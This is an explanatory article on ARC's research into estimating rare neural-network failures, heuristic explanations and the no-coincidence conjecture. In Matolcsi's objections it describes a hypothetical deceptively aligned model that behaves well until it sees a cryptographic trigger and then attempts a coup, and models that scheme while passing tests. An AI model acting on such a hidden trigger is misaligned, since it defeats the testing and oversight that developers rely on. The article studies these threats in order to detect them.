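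The researchers generated inputs in eight ways, including strings of hexadecimal digits, Python code ending in a colon, and English and Spanish words. They always chose the token at each position independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each network on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each type and counted how often each output token appeared. For each network and input type, they kept up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many random inputs, even the most common target would appear less than once on average.

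Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, it counts as p(x)/q(x) if it produces the target and zero if it doesn't. The average is the estimate. Suppose the network outputs the target only when an input starts with a certain token, which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. If the new distribution raises that chance to 50%, half of the sampled inputs produce the target, and each of those counts as two in a million. The average is then one in a million, which is the correct answer.

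Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws a new batch of inputs and repeats. It can miss the target if only a combination of tokens produces it, for instance if the last two tokens have to match.

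Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find combinations. It starts with a random input and repeatedly proposes to replace one token, favouring replacements that the gradient suggests. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that, in the long run, makes it visit inputs in proportion to

p(x) × exp(target's logit / T)

where a lower T favours high logits more strongly. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training.

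The other family, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the network's activations or logits and uses it to estimate events that never occurred in the sample. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one and assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is closer to ARC's heuristic arguments, because it presumes independence:

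1. Run the network on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the smallest set of activations that would make the network output the target, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, and calculate how many of the combinations produce the target.

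This gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a program can count the successful ones by sorting, without checking each one. QLD needs roughly 10,000 samples to detect an event with a probability of one in 100 million if both parts contribute equally to it, while ordinary sampling needs about 100 million. QLD has no advantage if only one part matters.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

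p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The loss is undefined for estimates of zero, which several methods often produced. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. These are the average losses over the eight input types, where lower is better:

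| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average. As models went from one layer to four, QLD's advantage over a constant guess shrank from 0.80 to 0.46, while MHIS's grew from 0.94 to 1.15. The better method also depended on the input type. With four layers, MHIS scored 0.55 to QLD's 2.39 (lower is better) on prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", but QLD scored 1.77 to MHIS's 2.19 on Spanish words.

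When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while but never matched importance sampling. They concluded that QLD's independence assumption was limiting it. They also noted that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, whereas real catastrophes would probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

### What the result meant for ARC

QLD, the method closest to ARC's ideas, had lost, and Matolcsi called this a negative result for those ideas. It was not a strong test of them, because QLD uses only the last layer's activations, and Hilton said the methods ARC hoped for would make much more use of the layers in between. Still, QLD's advantage was smaller in deeper networks, which is a bad sign for a method that is supposed to work on very large ones.

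Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces 256 zeros, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the bits as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input. Extrapolation might also provide a new way to train models. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is ordinary adversarial training, because it uses the bad inputs that the sampling found, but lowering an estimate like QLD's does not require any bad inputs.

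By the time of Hilton's talk, ARC had turned to a simpler case, networks with random weights.

### Matolcsi's objections

The experiment used inputs with a known distribution, but Matolcsi doubted that LPE could give useful estimates for the inputs a model receives in the real world. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in only two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Whether they occur together depends on how people write, and a developer may be unable to learn that by studying the model.

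ARC replied that an estimate only needs to be as accurate as the information in the model allows. If the model's weights represent a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but then saw little everyday use for the estimates, because a model usually contains no information about how often something will trigger it.

He was more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to lower in training, and thought experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. But the red team would still have to invent a distribution of realistic inputs that includes a trigger it can't identify, and training might lower the estimate without making the model any safer.

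Matolcsi also described a case in which the probability of catastrophe is too small for an estimator to detect. A deceptively aligned model could decide to behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number mentioned earlier. Once computers were powerful enough to factor the number, the model would recognise the factors and attempt a coup. A distribution that includes random guesses at the factors would produce the right ones with a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a very good estimator would probably make errors much larger than that, so training the model to lower the estimate would be unlikely to change its plan.

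ARC had already acknowledged that a model might be triggered only by the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. It hoped an estimator could learn to anticipate the same future inputs as the model, a problem it considered closely related to ELK. Hilton later suggested that a red team could define a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as one over all inputs that SHA-256 or a similar function turns into a long string of zeros. A red team could do the same with the factors of RSA-2048, but it would first have to guess that they were the trigger. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution to this problem, and the ARC researcher who replied to his series counted it among the objections that worried him most.

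Matolcsi's biggest worry was that LPE might not work at all. He asked how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in many unlikely ways. If the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

ARC agreed that accurate estimates are impossible in general, but again replied that an estimate only has to reflect the information available to the model or its training process. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies a logical formula made of 100 conditions, each of which holds for 7/8 of random inputs. If the conditions are independent, the probability is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. This is a sensible estimate if someone chose the formula at random, even if nobody can tell whether any input satisfies it.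 It could be badly wrong if training selected a formula that many inputs satisfy, but an estimator that followed the training could use the same information that led to that selection. ARC therefore wanted to start with an estimate for a random network and update it throughout training.

Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what it means for a training process to "know" a probability, and still could not explain it. He thought that if ARC meant the probability that a scheming model itself assigns to its signal, extracting it would be the ELK problem again. The objection is strong because ARC's argument that rough estimates are good enough depends on a standard that ARC has explained only through analogies.

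### Later work on forecasting rare failures

Other researchers have mostly tried to predict rare failures from tests, without explaining the network. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query leads to a harmful answer, since the same query can produce different answers. They also studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

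Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Jones and his co-authors fitted a trend of this kind to the ten highest probabilities in each test set.

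They tested it on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000 queries, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Developers could use it to anticipate failures that become likely with heavy use, but there would be no trend to extrapolate if a model failed only in response to a signal that never appears in tests.

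Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers instead of single tokens. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change to estimate how often the original model would give them. They also used these estimates to forecast the risk from new queries, and tested the forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. For example, if 99.9% of queries fall below some level of risk, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

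In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that Wu and Hilton's benchmark had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. They introduced a loss that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were usually too high. The fitted adjustment may therefore have helped importance sampling in the 2024 results.

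Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that searches among possible activations instead of inputs. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If one in ten passes each of eight thresholds, the estimate is one in 100 million. When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with QLD on the two-layer network. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat it because QLD's estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates to the distribution it assumes for the activations. That distribution, like QLD, relies on a presumption of independence.

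## Whether every behaviour has an explanation, and what counts as one, 2024 to 2026

ARC's plans for detecting anomalies and estimating rare failures both start with an explanation of what a network does. Nobody had shown that a large trained network has such an explanation, and it was unclear how to tell a good one from a bad one. In 2024 ARC published a way to score explanations, and in 2025 it published a conjecture about when they exist. Matolcsi argued that the plan would probably fail because of the facts a network learns from data. Christiano's answer in 2026 was much bolder than anything ARC had told Matolcsi while he worked there.

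### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) starts from research ARC had supported, in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. A proof that checks every input gives the tightest bound but is very long, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave tighter bounds for the same length.

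ARC took this as a sign that better explanations make for shorter proofs. But a proof has to allow for the worst case in every incidental interaction between parts of the network, so the bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network. It estimated these interactions instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds were.

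Surprise accounting applies the same trade-off to explanations that aren't proofs:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the choices in the explanation that could easily have gone another way. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. Both are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise.

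ARC's example is a circuit that looks random but always outputs 1. Eight input bits enter a tree of seven AND and OR gates, and some of the bits first pass through NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1. The same bits also enter a second tree, and a final OR gate combines the two results.

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced either output, so the surprise is 256 bits. Pointing out that the final gate is an OR gate takes one bit. Such a gate outputs 1 for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

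The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Where a bit enters one tree directly, it enters the other through a NOT gate, while deeper in the trees the NOT gates match. Stating this takes 15 bits and hardly changes the total. But with another seven bits, the explanation can add that wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. The second tree therefore always gives the opposite result to the first, so one of them is always 1, which completes the explanation.

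| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

This method also determines whether a list of outputs can count as an explanation. In a version of the circuit with two inputs, the full explanation would take 5 bits and a list of the four outputs only 4, so the list is better. With four inputs, the explanation takes 11 bits and the list 16. ARC accepts a list whenever nothing else has a lower total, as may happen when a network has simply memorised some facts.

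ARC hoped to write a general explanation with many adjustable numbers and use gradient descent to reduce its total surprise while the network was training. The explanation could then show something that tests had not. For example, if tests showed only that the circuit outputs 1 at least 99% of the time, the 23-bit explanation would probably still score best, and it implies that the circuit always outputs 1. But the bits are easy to count in this circuit because each gate could obviously have been one of two kinds. In a trained network, it is much less clear which choices were free or how likely each was, and the score depends on both.

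A good score also doesn't determine what an estimator should conclude from an explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* required that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, and added a stronger condition called error orthogonality. An estimate of one quantity should not help to predict the error in an estimate of another, if the second estimate already used the same arguments. In the square-root example, an estimator that has seen the sixth digit of √101 should not be able to use that digit to tell whether its estimate of the sum is too high. In symbols, if π₁ and π₂ are parts of π,

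G((Y − G(Y|π)) × G(X|π₁) | π₂) = 0

ARC worried that an estimator could satisfy such conditions by recognising its own code in the question and returning whatever answer they required.

### One theory for all networks

In 2024 ARC also published a research overview in which all of its plans depended on heuristic explanations. In a comment on the overview, Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to AI from mathematics, agreed that it was useful to study which parts of a network researchers can treat as independent. But he saw little evidence that a universal theory of interpretability should come from this idea.

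Vaintrob compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Wolfram could draw a diagram in which all of science follows from cellular automata, but that would not be evidence that it does. Vaintrob thought surprise accounting was excellent for judging an existing explanation but did not show how to find one. He also wanted to see guesses about real networks, such as which independence assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in an image classifier. He recommended working outwards from examples, as physicists had done when they noticed that very different materials behaved alike and developed a theory to explain why.

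Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations rather than stories that people can follow, partly because interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. He was less committed to ARC's more specific ideas, and thought in hindsight that ARC had focused too much on the most specific ones. Vaintrob objected that judging explanations by their practical use would have denied Darwin credit until someone used his theory to breed better crops.

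Hilton added that ARC was already trying out its ideas on toy networks. His reply makes a reasonable case for using mathematics but gives little reason to expect that one formal language will work for every network.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from a belief about mathematics in general. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, takes this belief from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians trust some unproved statements, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Gowers proposed that whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, someone should be able to say why, even without a proof. Mathematicians see no sign of such a reason, so they assume that the digits are evenly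 spread.

If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, a person reasoning from experience would predict about 11% in the next million. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, which might not apply to later digits.

ARC's version adds that the explanation should not be much longer than the statement it explains. Neyman applies the principle to neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in its structure explained it. He writes in a note opening the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that ARC's belief in the resulting conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the whole agenda. ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023 but had not worked on it directly for some time.

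The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a program V, which receives C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

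1. For every C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means that the running time, or the length of π, grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that does too. That should happen about a million times. The probability that it never happens is

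(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, this is one divided by a number with about 455,000 digits. ARC suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates. For n = 20, the number of such circuits has at most about 70,000 digits, so chance alone should not give even one of them property P. But some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. For that circuit, the advice π could simply be the fact that it flips every bit.

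V does not have to check a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the others. It has about a 37% chance of having property P, and V may be unable to determine whether it does. Since V must accept every circuit that has the property, it should be enough for π to identify the unchanged bits, even though V will then accept some circuits that don't have the property.

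ARC had first tried simpler settings. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1, but V could detect this without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. In another, the coincidence was that a random network of points and lines contains far too many triangles. The principle was true there, but for a reason ARC found uninteresting. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons.

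### Why the conjecture could be false

If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists and ARC think this is false. But ARC expects the 99% version to be much easier to satisfy, because V only has to detect non-random structure that might give a circuit property P. For instance, V could accept any circuit with a very unusual mix of gates, since hardly any random circuit has one. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists nonetheless think the conjecture is false.

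One critic in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself, a view associated with Wolfram. For example, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no particular reason. Hilton replied that ARC does not expect a reason for facts like these. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by luck. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to occur by luck in any of the possible cases, which is why ARC chose a property as rare as P. The critic was not persuaded and expected any system of heuristic arguments to miss some truths, just as every system of proof does.

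ARC has some evidence from small circuits. Neyman reported that when the researchers generated small random circuits with property P, they could immediately see from each circuit's structure why it had the property. It is unclear whether this also holds for large circuits, which have more room for structure that is hard to find.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions in which V wrongly accepts only an arbitrarily small share of circuits. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. ARC found the stronger versions plausible too, because they allow V to run for much longer as the permitted share of errors shrinks.

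The same post points out that disproving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC says it would want to know if the conjecture were false and might then change direction, but neither a proof nor a disproof is likely to settle the question. Researchers may learn more by proposing a specific V and looking for circuits that defeat it.

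### A version for wide neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version of the conjecture about neural networks instead of circuits. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions, because otherwise a property that looks like an outrageous coincidence might be common and need no explanation.

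They tracked how similarly a wide network with random weights responds to two different inputs. Many networks apply a function in each layer that replaces negative values with zero. This makes the two responses more alike with each layer. If their correlation is 0.5 in one layer, it is 0.61 in the next, then 0.68 and 0.74, and it approaches 1. Subtracting about 0.40 from the function's output makes its average zero for normally distributed values. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and approaches zero.

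Using an approximation that ignores some small effects of limited width, Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, in general, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. Their conjecture uses tanh, an S-shaped function that meets both conditions. The network has n inputs and n outputs, and the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output in which all n numbers are negative. As in ARC's version, V must accept every network with this property when given the right advice, and must reject 99% of random networks whatever advice it is given.

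As stated, this conjecture seems to need a correction, because the property is not rare. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs among 2ⁿ is one. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input. V would have to accept all of these networks, but it is allowed to accept only 1% of random networks. Requiring fewer outputs to be negative would make the property rare, much as ARC's conjecture concerns only n of the 3n output bits.

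Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If some version is true, they would count that as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If no version is true, networks that nobody can explain may be common, and researchers should expect to find them inside AI systems.

### Brute facts and limited capacity

The networks ARC worries about are not random, and much of their behaviour depends on facts about the world. In the first post of his 2025 series, Matolcsi called this his biggest fear about finding explanations. He also thought the no-coincidence principle was dubious in mathematics. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly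 expect it to be true, but ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that it was false or that everyone had missed the explanation.

The early language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves decades of American politics, which the network's weights do not contain. Anyone explaining the network therefore has to accept the pairing as a brute fact, which Matolcsi called an empirical regularity. But they could then also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, which could conceal deceptive alignment.

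As Matolcsi described the plan, ARC did not intend to draw a sharp line between the two cases. A scoring rule would favour explanations that covered what mattered most, and the search for them would have a budget set as a percentage of the cost of training the model. He called the problem of spending this budget well "capacity allocation".

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewarded such connections might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything related to deception. ARC's answer, as for rare outputs, was that the explanation only had to include what the model itself had learned. Matolcsi thought ARC's experiments at the time did little to clarify what this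 meant, because they involved small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands.

One person defended the plan by noting that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. It makes a model memorise "Obama" but find a general rule for falling fruit, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise. A search for explanations that ran alongside training might make the same choices. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent only has to find a simple model that predicts well, and such a model could still be scheming. The search would also have to explain the scheming, even though this would not help predict the data, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't help.

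Tools and other agents raise further problems. If a model solves problems by running Python code, its accuracy depends on the Python interpreter, which is not part of the model. People also often explain events by someone's goals. A shopper expects to find food on the shelves because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there, though she has no idea where they buy it. An explanation of an advanced AI would need similar steps, particularly if the AI hired people or built other AIs. But an explanation based only on the vault AI's competence and its goal of making the cameras show a diamond would fit an honest defence and a fake screen equally well.

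Matolcsi also found the timing daunting. ARC wanted to start building the explanation at the beginning of training, when a language model is only learning to predict text, and later adapt it to whatever behaviour mattered. A developer still improving an old model might therefore have to train a new one from scratch to get such an explanation.

He put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He thought the research might still produce a useful technique. An ARC researcher who had hoped to postpone the question of empirical regularities later conceded that no realistic use of the theory could avoid it. The only exception ARC found was estimating a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs. Even there, generating realistic inputs would require another network trained on real data, and ARC would have to explain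 that network too.

### Christiano's answer in 2026

After returning to ARC, Christiano replied in a comment on Matolcsi's post that in 2025 ARC had still expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because the same reasoning might apply to "the model tells the truth".

ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. If a model plays chess against a known opponent, ARC should be able to calculate from the two programs how much losing a queen reduces the model's chance of winning. The result should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out many games. ARC can take as given only facts about data from an unknown source, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

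Christiano also thinks explanations no longer need capacity allocation. In ARC's newer picture, the estimator has a computing budget m, and its estimate of X is written G_m(X|π). For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, π would have roughly a trillion numbers and describe everything the network had learned. The same π should help to answer any typical question about the network, though a very specific question might need a little extra advice. π would leave out many unimportant details, which the estimator would work out as needed, so nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation.

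ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to model. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss, since this should include everything gradient descent could have taught the network. The same applies to facts about tools, for example that a calculator gives correct answers.

He would also prefer the simplest facts that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and only a tiny part of the network represents it. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would have to derive it from something simpler rather than adopt it as a brute fact.

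Christiano agreed with Matolcsi that an explanation cannot assume that a newly built AI will pursue the goals it was given. Even the AI that built it may not know whether it will. ARC does not promise that aligned systems will build aligned successors, but it hopes to give those systems the same techniques it would give human researchers.

The new position makes ARC's next task much clearer, because ARC can no longer blame brute facts about the world if it fails to explain a network that works entirely inside a Python interpreter. Christiano welcomes this because ARC will succeed or fail faster. But the task is also more ambitious, since π has to capture everything a network has learned, and the estimates have to be at least as good as those from testing, a standard ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Christiano accepts that the change moves much of the difficulty to the earlier steps.

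His answer about data is less developed. One pair of words is clearly simpler than a model's whole character, but a large model also learns many facts that fall in between, and ARC has not tested whether a preference for simple facts would sort these correctly. Christiano thinks ARC could test this fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and he considers it reasonable to wait until then. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to continue the argument.

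## Estimating network behaviour at least as well as sampling, 2025

Christiano's demand that an estimate be at least as good as testing comes from a change in ARC's goal in 2025. Until then, ARC had judged its estimators by desirable properties such as linearity and respect for proofs, but an estimator could have several of these and still be useless on a real network. ARC now asked whether an estimate based on a network's structure was at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

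In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman described the change and wrote that ARC was making faster progress than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. Researchers could now take one type of network or problem at a time and check, by experiment or by proof, whether their method kept up with sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they found the improvements behind their 2026 results on neural networks only because they were trying to beat sampling.

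Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any program, and a large random sample is rarely far from representative. But it ignores everything a developer might know about how the program works. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that raises an alarm only when a model's output meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one random input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of an alarm is then

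10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Seeing a single alarm would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately with about a million. The total of three million is roughly 300 billion times fewer, and knowing how the model produces each condition might reduce it further. The structure of a real network would be far more complicated.

### What "mechanistic" means

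The three-condition estimate still uses random inputs to measure each condition. ARC ultimately wants what it calls mechanistic estimates, which are derived entirely from a network's structure and follow its rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In ARC's June 2026 overview, Winer explains the difference with a problem about prime factors. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. For example, λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

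Suppose someone checks 10,000 of these numbers and finds that λ is +1 for 5,100 and −1 for 4,900, so the values add up to 200. There are two ways to turn this into an estimate:

Sampling: 200 / 10,000 = 0.02

Mechanistic: 200 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0000002

The sampling estimate extends the sample's excess of +1s to the other billion numbers in the same proportion. The mechanistic estimate starts by guessing that λ is +1 half the time and that its values for different numbers are unrelated. Each check then replaces the guess for one number with the correct value and leaves the other guesses unchanged. If the values of λ behave like coin flips, the true average will typically be within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate will be much closer to it than the sampling estimate.

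The mechanistic estimate would be very inaccurate if the starting guess were wrong. If λ were always +1, it would be about 0.00001 after 10,000 checks, while sampling would give the correct answer of 1. ARC accepts this because, under its no-coincidence principle, such a striking pattern should have a short explanation that would correct the estimate. For λ itself, Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the average is close to zero. They have not proved that the values are unrelated, but he says this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes.

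Choosing the 10,000 numbers at random would not make the second estimate less mechanistic. ARC had suggested in 2025 that avoiding random sampling was a rough sign that a method is mechanistic, though it acknowledged that this was not entirely correct. Winer's rule limits what can be inferred from the cases checked, and it also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, the rule forbids inferring from this that they are active together on others.

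Winer's exception for data from the outside world can also make estimates more accurate. Suppose a developer has T measurements of a normally distributed quantity with a variance of 1, but doesn't know that its mean is 0. A program outputs 1 whenever the quantity is positive, and she wants to know how often that will happen. She could count how often it happened in her data, with an expected squared error of 0.25/T. Or she could use the data only to learn about the world, by estimating the mean, and then calculate the answer from the program itself, which reduces the error to about 0.16/T.

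### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling, given a suitable explanation. In ARC's first version, M is a network's architecture (its design without the weights), θ is its weights, and M_θ(x) is its output on random input bits x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π that is at most a constant number of times longer than θ. For any tolerance ε, the estimate G(θ, π, ε) should then meet three conditions:

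1. **Running time:** G takes at most a constant times (1/ε²) × the time needed to run M_θ once.
2. **Error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
3. **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The tolerance ε determines how many samples G is compared against. If ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its squared error may be no larger than the expected squared error from those runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25. The squared error may then be at most 0.000025, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

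ARC limits the length of π because it wants to build the explanation while training the network, and a much longer explanation would slow this down. It also thinks the limit is reasonable in principle, because an object containing much more structure than its size allows would be an outrageous coincidence.

A hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits shows why an estimator might keep up with sampling. Mean propagation estimates that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%, and that gap is too large to be a coincidence across 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, which π can specify, as in ARC's 2022 circuits.

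Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. These bits have 1,024 combinations, and the circuit happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of them. The explanation π then only has to point out that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can spend its time checking combinations. If it can't check them all, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1. Assuming that the 1,024 outputs have no further pattern, the typical errors are:

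| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Estimator told that ten bits matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

The explanation reduces the error by a factor of ten with ten runs, but only by half with 512. ARC expects many computations to have a range like this, where the remaining randomness has no explanation and an estimator can do little except check cases. This is why ARC's principle is only that an estimator can match sampling.

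One reader objected that random sampling is a weak baseline, because some other methods that use samples are better. In the 2024 experiment, importance sampling had outperformed the method closest to ARC's ideas. ARC replied that the principle almost covers these methods too. A sophisticated sampler is a program that takes random bits and returns an estimate, so one can treat the whole sampler as M. The principle then requires a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as one run of the sampler and takes about as long. ARC conceded that the argument is not quite complete, since the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and each sampler counts as a new architecture.

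### Explanations that contain the answer

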